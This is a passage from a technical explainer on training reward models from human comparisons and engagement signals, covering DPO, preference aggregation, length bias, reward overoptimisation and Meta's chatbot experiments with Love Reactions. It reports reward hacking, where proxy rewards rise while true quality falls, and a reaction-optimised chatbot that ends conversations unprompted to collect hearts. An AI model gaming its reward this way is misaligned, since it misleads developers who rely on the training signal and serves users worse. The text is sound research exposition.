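The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about those opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to increase happiness and reduce the other three, since this should bring people back to the site. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results for the content of the tweets.

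Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose, but this does not show that they disliked the ranking as a whole. The participants were paid survey workers who used Chrome, the study covered two weeks, and the algorithm has changed since. Each person rated only the top of a feed, in a survey instead of during normal use. The ratings measure immediate reactions, so they can't show whether months of such a feed would change anyone's politics.

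There are still good reasons to use behaviour, besides its being plentiful and easy to collect. Stated preferences have errors too, since people may name documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them. Randomised experiments at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, even though they could switch to the chronological one. Some behaviour is also more deliberate than the rest. Buying a product or subscribing to a channel is much stronger evidence of a considered choice than pausing over a video.

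Milli and colleagues also tested ranking by stated preference, building a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have reinforced users' existing views. They describe this part of the study as exploratory, and they could select only from tweets they had already collected.

A service can ask a small sample of users which items they valued, then train a model to predict the answers from behaviour. Similarly, an earlier method from Milli and colleagues counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. If people linger on angry posts but seldom say they want more of them, lingering no longer raises the rank of those posts.

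## Training a reward model from human comparisons

A service can ask people which of two things they prefer instead of inferring it from a pause or a reply. Developers of language models collect millions of these comparisons to train reward models, which score a language model's responses. Scoring responses to a prompt is much like ranking documents for a query.

| Search | Language model |
|---|---|
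| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Ranker's score | Reward |
| Candidates from an index | Responses that a language model generates |
| Assessor | Labeller |

Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The network reads the prompt and the response together, as a cross-encoder does in search. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if only the new layer is trained, training is logistic regression on the difference between the internal features of the two responses being compared. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters computes 4,096 such features for each response. The ranking SVM also classified differences between feature lists.

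For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)=\log\bigl(1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}\bigr),$$

which is RankNet's logistic loss with rewards as the scores.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this loss to software agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model scored every step, and a clip's score was the sum of its step scores. Ties got a target of 0.5, and the researchers discarded pairs that the person couldn't compare. Most choices took three to five seconds, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

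They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that 10% of choices were random, which changes the Bradley–Terry probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\text{lead})+0.05$. This greatly reduces the influence of pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. At a lead of −5, the gradient with respect to the lead has size 0.99 under the ordinary logistic loss and 0.11 under the adjusted loss. At a lead of −1, the sizes are 0.73 and 0.61. The adjustment suits data in which a confident model is more likely to be right than a label that contradicts it.

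Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers trained reward models on up to 64,000 of these comparisons. The researchers credit their approach to earlier work on learning to rank, including work on clicks. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

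*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) then applied the method to general instructions and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model responses, and the reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts. Labellers who produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group hired without the screening test agreed on 77.3%. In the 2020 study, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time when comparing summaries.

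The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The highest accuracy a model could reach may be above 72.6%, the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. If every pair split labellers in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin flips, the best possible accuracy would be only 72.6%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

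### Ranking several responses at once

Reading a prompt takes time, so the InstructGPT team asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The labellers could mark ties, which the team dropped from the training data.

At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each of nine responses appeared in eight separate pairs and therefore affected eight separate updates. The team then put all the pairs for a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses:

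$$L=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),$$

where $K$ is the number of responses. This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, since the network scores nine responses once each, whereas 36 separate pairs would require 72 scores. RankNet's developers had made the same saving by adding up the pushes on each document before updating the model.

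Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which is separate from the statistical survey of the same title, gives this as a second reason for the grouping. The reward model still overfitted when trained on the whole data set more than once, so the team made only one pass through the data.

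### Direct preference optimisation

Developers use the reward model to train a language model to give better responses, usually through reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

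Their derivation starts from the goal that reinforcement learning pursues. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this training. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. For a fixed reward, the best possible model has a known formula:

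$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up over every possible response, which is impractical. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the logistic loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

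$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is RankNet's loss, with each response's score equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before training.

Suppose a model can give only three responses, with original probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the best model gives them with probabilities 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179. The logarithms of the ratios of new to original probability are 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.027, so the differences between responses are the same as the differences between their true rewards.

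Pairwise losses depend only on differences between scores, so the rewards for each prompt can have a different offset, just as the scores for each query can in search. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best model unchanged. Thresholds on the reward are still unreliable, as they are in search. The InstructGPT team shifted all rewards so that the labellers' example answers averaged zero, but a single shift can't remove offsets that differ between prompts.

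DPO's gradient also has the same form as RankNet's. Training on each pair raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning, and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. They tested language models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

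### Listwise versions

If DPO uses RankNet's loss, other ranking losses should have DPO-style counterparts too. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) develops several, all using DPO's log ratio as the score.

| Ranking loss | Method for language models |
|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (RankNet) | DPO |
| Pairwise hinge (ranking SVM) | SLiC, in a normalised form |
| ListMLE (Plackett–Luce) | The listwise version of DPO, and PRO |
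| NDCG-style weights on logistic pairs | LiPO-λ |

The last method, LiPO-λ, was new. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a swap weight like LambdaRank's, which depends on the size of the labels as well as their order. Suppose three responses have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and three others have 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. DPO treats the two lists identically, although the second is nearly a tie. In LiPO-λ, the gap in gain between the best and worst responses is about 50 times larger in the first list.

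To compare the losses, Liu and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt with a 770-million-parameter model. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons then scored every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. On summaries of Reddit posts and a set of assistant dialogues, LiPO-λ did better than DPO, SLiC and the ListMLE methods. DPO also improved when it had more than two responses per prompt, but LiPO-λ improved more and kept improving as the lists got longer.

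These experiments mostly test how well each loss reproduces one model's preferences, because that model was used both to label the data and to choose which version of each trained model to keep. LiPO-λ also did best in a further test on OpenAssistant, where people had ranked several responses. When labellers have judged only one pair per prompt, listwise methods offer no advantage over pairwise ones.

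### Preferred responses that stay unlikely

A model trained on preferences often still finds the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most of the leading preference-trained models gave the preferred response the higher probability in less than 60% of pairs in common data sets, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

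Part of the explanation is that DPO's score measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is. Suppose the original model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, perhaps because the preferred one is longer and each extra word lowers its probability. Training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The DPO score ranks the pair correctly, but the rejected response is still 250 times as likely.

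Even perfect training might not make the preferred response the more likely one. If 60% of labellers prefer the first response, the optimal reward difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With $\beta=0.1$, this changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 58, so a rejected response that was about 1,000 times as likely before training would still be about 17 times as likely afterwards. The order would reverse only if about two-thirds of labellers or more preferred the first response. The 2024 paper calculates an "idealised" ranking accuracy that allows for this limit, and finds that real models fall well short of it. It attributes the remaining gap to the DPO loss, which is poor at correcting even mild ranking errors in the original model.

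The loss can also fall while both responses become less likely. Halving the preferred response's probability and dividing the rejected one's by eight gives the same loss as doubling the first and halving the second. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no labeller has compared.

A model with low ranking accuracy can still give good answers. The usual test of answer quality is the win rate, the share of prompts for which judges prefer the model's response to another model's. Ranking accuracy tracked the win rate closely while the trained model stayed near the original, but the paper claims this relationship only for that case. A developer who needs to rank existing responses should therefore test DPO's log ratio or a separate reward model on held-out pairs, rather than assume that the more probable response is better.

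### When Bradley–Terry does not hold

Reward models and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which real preferences may not fit. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) asked what training recovers when preferences don't fit the model.

The logistic loss provably finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to people's actual choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is also used in the DPO penalty, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. With more data, the estimate converges to this closest fit, which differs from the actual probabilities when Bradley–Terry doesn't hold. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when Bradley–Terry held and by 6.6 when it didn't. The learned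 scores were close to those of the closest fit in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the scores had settled would not notice the larger error.

They also identify a way of collecting data that makes Bradley–Terry hold automatically. If one process generates the winners and another generates the losers, and the two draws are independent once the prompt is fixed, the correct score is

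$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two processes produce the response. A response that the good process produces four times as often as the bad one has a score of 1.39. The condition can fail when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, since the two responses then depend on each other. This is a common way to make training pairs, so it deserves a check.

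### Two groups of annotators

Suppose annotators compare three responses to a question about a risky medical treatment. Response A answers fully with no warning, B answers fully with a warning, and C refuses to answer. From best to worst, the 60% of annotators who mainly want help rank them A, B, C, and the 40% who mainly want caution rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always chooses according to their ranking. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model learns the following.

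| Pair | People who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the other two.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explained this kind of result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that when people judge by different, unrecorded criteria, preference learning on their pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response, which here is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

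There is a case for B, the Borda winner, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. But even if the annotators' opinions stay the same, the result can change with which responses the developer includes and how often each pair is compared. Without the refusal, the only comparison left is A against B, which A wins 60% to 40%. If the refusal stays but 80% of comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the reward model scores A 0.29 above B instead of 0.31 below.

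The training data also doesn't show whether a 60–40 split comes from two groups who are certain of their views or from one group that finds the choice difficult. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In the example, A would have a wide distribution and B a narrow one, so a cautious developer could penalise responses that some people strongly dislike. In their experiment on data that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, this penalty made the system less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

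The developer can also record who judged each pair and include the annotator's group in the context. The model could then reproduce both groups' rankings exactly, but the developer would still have to decide which group's score to use for a new user.

Changing the instructions can create the same conflict within one group of labellers. The InstructGPT team told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on comparisons made under both sets of instructions would have learned a compromise that neither set described.

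### Length and style

A labeller sees both responses, so the main biases come from how a response looks, as with eye-catching titles in search results. The most persistent bias is towards longer responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured it by having labellers make small edits that improved a summary. A second group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than people were.

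Models trained on the rewards also wrote longer summaries, and people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones. When the researchers controlled for length, that preference fell by about 5 percentage points, to around 65%, so length explained some but not most of the improvement. They had already limited the effect by keeping only posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or parts of words).

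In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on response length reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning in their experiments.

One correction for length bias adds a term during training for the difference in length between the two responses, as Chatbot Arena's style control does when fitting votes. The finished reward model omits this term, just as a two-tower click model drops its bias tower. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) adds such a term to DPO. Similar terms could correct for lists, bold text or emojis.

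As with style control, the length term can also absorb some real quality. Search engines can measure position bias by moving results, but length has no exact equivalent because lengthening a response changes its text. The nearest substitute is to have people compare some responses with rewrites that are longer without adding information, or shorter without losing any. These pairs can test a correction or go into the training data. Order effects are easier to deal with because the interface can randomise which response labellers see first.

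### Choosing which pairs to label

Labelling responses costs more than generating them, so a developer can generate many and label only the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs of video clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

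Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derived a rule for DPO that requires no labels in advance. A pair is informative to the extent that its two responses differ in ways that affect the final model. They measure this with two matrices. $\Sigma_D$ describes the directions in which the chosen pairs differ, and $I$ describes how much an error in each direction changes the model's behaviour. With $n$ labels, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most a constant times

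$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the inverse, or its nearest equivalent when some directions have no data. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over possible true parameters, so no other way of using the labels can do much better. The true matrices depend on preferences nobody has collected yet, so the practical rule calculates both from the original model.

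For example, suppose each pair of responses differs by one unit in either tone or correctness, but not both, and errors about correctness matter four times as much as errors about tone. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to tone pairs, the trace is $1/p+4/(1-p)$. It is about 41 when 90% of the labels go to tone pairs, 10 with an even split, and 9, its minimum, when one-third do. The 90% split would therefore need about 4.6 times as many labels as the one-third split to reach the same bound.

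In simulations where the theory's assumptions held, the practical rule did almost as well as one that used the true preferences. It needed fewer labels than uniform sampling, and it easily beat choosing the responses the original model was most likely to give.

Two experiments used real language models. In the first, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews, and the rule selected either 175 of 1,000 prompts or, for each of 175 prompts, one pair from eight responses. Either way, the trained model achieved a higher sentiment score for the same distance from the original model. In the second, the rule selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public data set of assistant dialogues. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with the data set's own chosen responses. It preferred the model's responses more often when the rule had selected the training pairs than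 when the same number of pairs had been selected arbitrarily.

Han and colleagues compared their rule only with arbitrary selection in these two experiments, so other methods of choosing informative pairs might work better. They also selected half of an existing data set, which is different from deciding what to label from scratch.

Pukdee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coverage. Training pairs are useful if any two scoring functions that differ on the test responses also differ on those pairs, a property they call connectivity. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets, trained a final layer on fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested every version on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

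| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest gap between scores but still beat the two safety-related data sets, which the researchers attribute to its higher connectivity. Four data sets are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that training on general questions helps with general questions. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the table doesn't show accuracy on human choices.

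In the simulations, connectivity and accuracy both fell when the losing responses came almost entirely from the worst responses or almost entirely from the best, which make difficult pairs. A mixture seems safer, as with negative sampling in recommenders.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, but early signs suggested that this was not enough. The InstructGPT team found that a reward model with 175 billion parameters could fit held-out comparisons better than one with 6 billion. In preliminary experiments, however, the smaller model produced equally strong language models and was more stable to train.

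Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards, so two reward models can order every pair identically and still lead to very different language models. In the formula behind DPO with $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7, while a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Changing $\beta$ compensates if one set of rewards is ten times the other, but not if the gaps are small for some prompts and large for others. Pukdee and colleagues cite work by Razin and others suggesting that rewards with a high variance are more effective for training.

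As in search, accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, wherever it occurs in the order. If a system generates several responses and shows only the one with the highest reward, a mistake in the order of the two worst doesn't matter.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) is closer to this use than the original RewardBench. For most of its prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four instead of two. A model that scores the good response above any given bad one 80% of the time would score it above all three only 51% of the time if its errors were independent. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark, partly because the new prompts were harder.

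Scores on *RewardBench 2* predicted well how much a reward model helped in choosing the best of several responses. They were a poorer guide to reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different base model than the model being trained. Wen and colleagues (2024) had found only a weak positive correlation, in a synthetic setting, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it, and reward models with similar accuracy gave quite different results.

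A benchmark score is therefore most useful for eliminating weak reward models. To choose among the rest, a developer can have each one pick the best of several responses from the language model to be trained, ask people to compare the picks, and then run a short training test with the two or three reward models that do best.

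## Optimising a language model for the learned score and for user reactions

A search ranker sorts pages that already exist, so an error in its scores can only move a page up or down the list. A language model writes new responses, and training makes the ones that a reward model scores highly more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, the language model will produce more of it, even if such responses were so rare at first that labellers never compared one.

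### Best-of-n selection and policy training

Best-of-$n$ selection is the method closest to search. The language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change.

Policy training changes the language model itself, which is called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. This is the reinforcement learning step that DPO avoids. It maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that model.

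Both methods can go wrong even when the reward model looks accurate, as in this example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A language model gives response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The true qualities of A, B and C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only C has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Among pairs of different responses from this model, the better response has the higher reward 92% of the time, because C is rare.

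| Method | Average reward | Average quality | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.454 | 0.743 | 2% |
| Best of 4 | 0.537 | 0.844 | 8% |
| Best of 16 | 0.568 | 0.762 | 28% |
| Best of 100 | 0.627 | 0.466 | 87% |
| Policy training, β = 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 9% |
| Policy training, β = 0.02 | 0.626 | 0.471 | 86% |

A little optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which improves quality. Further optimisation replaces A with C, so the reward keeps rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

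### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in their place. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised language models for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

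The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when $d$ is 2, or about 150 responses per prompt. With 22,000 responses it falls to 0.6. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

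With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller model's.

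The widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They separate two causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any gain in the proxy is noise. But the gold score still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the gold score's decline. The second cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may also favour answers far longer than anyone wants.

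The gold standard in this experiment was another reward model of the same general design, so the exact curves may not apply to human judgement. The experiment also does not measure the difference between what people choose and what they want, which matters most when the training signal comes from users' reactions.

### Evidence since 2022

Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but it did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

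The true reward may also never rise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a hand-written reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. That reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored responses, while the true reward stayed near zero. The definition of overoptimisation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) requires the true reward to fall as the proxy rises, so this case doesn't strictly qualify. But a developer watching only the training reward would see it rise in both cases.

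*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also observes that earlier work often takes the reward model as given, without examining how much optimisation its preference data can support. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several ways other research has tried to improve the reward model itself, including combining several reward models and collecting new comparisons during training.

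### When retraining makes the problem worse

Collecting new comparisons during training can help correct the reward model's errors. If the language model has started giving response C, people can compare C with A, and the next reward model will learn that A is better. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

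The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant between rounds. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, examine how this can fail. The language model generates the responses that train the next reward model, so it affects its own future rewards, but standard training treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term. The full reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

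$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle \bar g,\,I(x,y)\rangle,$$

where $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would shift if this response had slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which shifting them raises the average reward.

This is too expensive to compute for a large model. A simpler version considers only how training on a response changes that response's own reward. If the reward model learns from numerical ratings with squared error, the extra term becomes

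$$-(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2,$$

where $U$ is the response's true value and $\nabla r$ is the gradient of its reward with respect to the reward model's parameters. A response with a reward of 3, a true value of 1 and a squared gradient of 0.5 gets a correction of −1, so its effective reward is 2. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. For pairwise comparisons, $r-U$ becomes the reward model's predicted chance that the response wins minus the true chance.

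Without the extra term, the language model moves towards overrated responses, and the next round's training data comes mostly from them. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on such data can reinforce the error instead of correcting it, and call the result alignment collapse. In a small simulation, standard training approached the best response and then drifted away, while training with the extra term converged to it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model often helped even without the extra term.

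They also tested the method on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the training code picked the best of eight responses, and another Llama model stood in for human labellers. Excluding ties, a separate model judged the corrected model's answers better than the standard one's 63.2% of the time. But this version needed the simulated labeller's true preferences when choosing responses, and a developer who had those could use them directly to choose. A practical version estimated the error from the change between two successive reward models. It won 54.6% of the time excluding ties, or 52.5% counting each of its many ties as half a win.

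The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which limits what it can learn and may have made collapse more likely. The evidence justifies testing a retrained reward model on comparisons that don't come from the latest language model, but it doesn't show that large systems collapse in this way. The correction also depends on accurate new labels, since it would steer the model towards any response that misleads the labellers.

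### The case for learning from users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that users are a better source of feedback than paid annotators. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and know what they wanted from a conversation. User feedback is also free and keeps arriving as people's questions change. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that it could also help a model adapt to individual users.

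Han and colleagues at Meta found some evidence that reactions reflect satisfaction. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a response with a heart, called a Love Reaction. An increase of 10 percentage points in a new user's rate of Love Reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

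Unlike a results page, a chatbot usually shows one response at a time, so the log contains reactions to single responses and no pairs. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Han and colleagues took a public set of human comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had not. A pointwise reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the original comparisons. However, the labels came from people who had seen both responses, so they were probably more informative than ordinary reactions.

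### Meta's Love Reactions

Users leave a Love Reaction on about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues collected 1 million examples, raised the share with a reaction to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get one. On later conversations it had an AUC of 0.85.

They then scored ten earlier chatbot models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of Love Reactions when each model went live. But no one had optimised these ten models for Love Reactions, so the correlation doesn't show whether the score stays reliable when training pushes it up.

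To test that, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using best-of-4 selection and a KL penalty. All three versions used the same weights for the helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) reward models, but different weights for the Love score. Each version then answered about 1 million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on Love score | Change in Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
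|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the larger gain from 18.7% to 37.4%. Both intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user may send many. Han and colleagues also report the loss in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero.

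The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heavily optimised version also ended conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. Even the version with the smaller weight answered one greeting as if the conversation were over. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

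Unlike in Gao and colleagues' result, the real reactions rose along with the predicted ones. The average predicted score increased by 18% and 33%, more than the gains of 9.7% and 28% among live users. The score was still a useful guide to reactions, but a heart is an incomplete measure of a good answer. The classifier was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Training a better classifier on the same hearts would not fix these problems.

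### CharacterFlywheel: using signals to select data

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of reactions at Meta. The team developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback.

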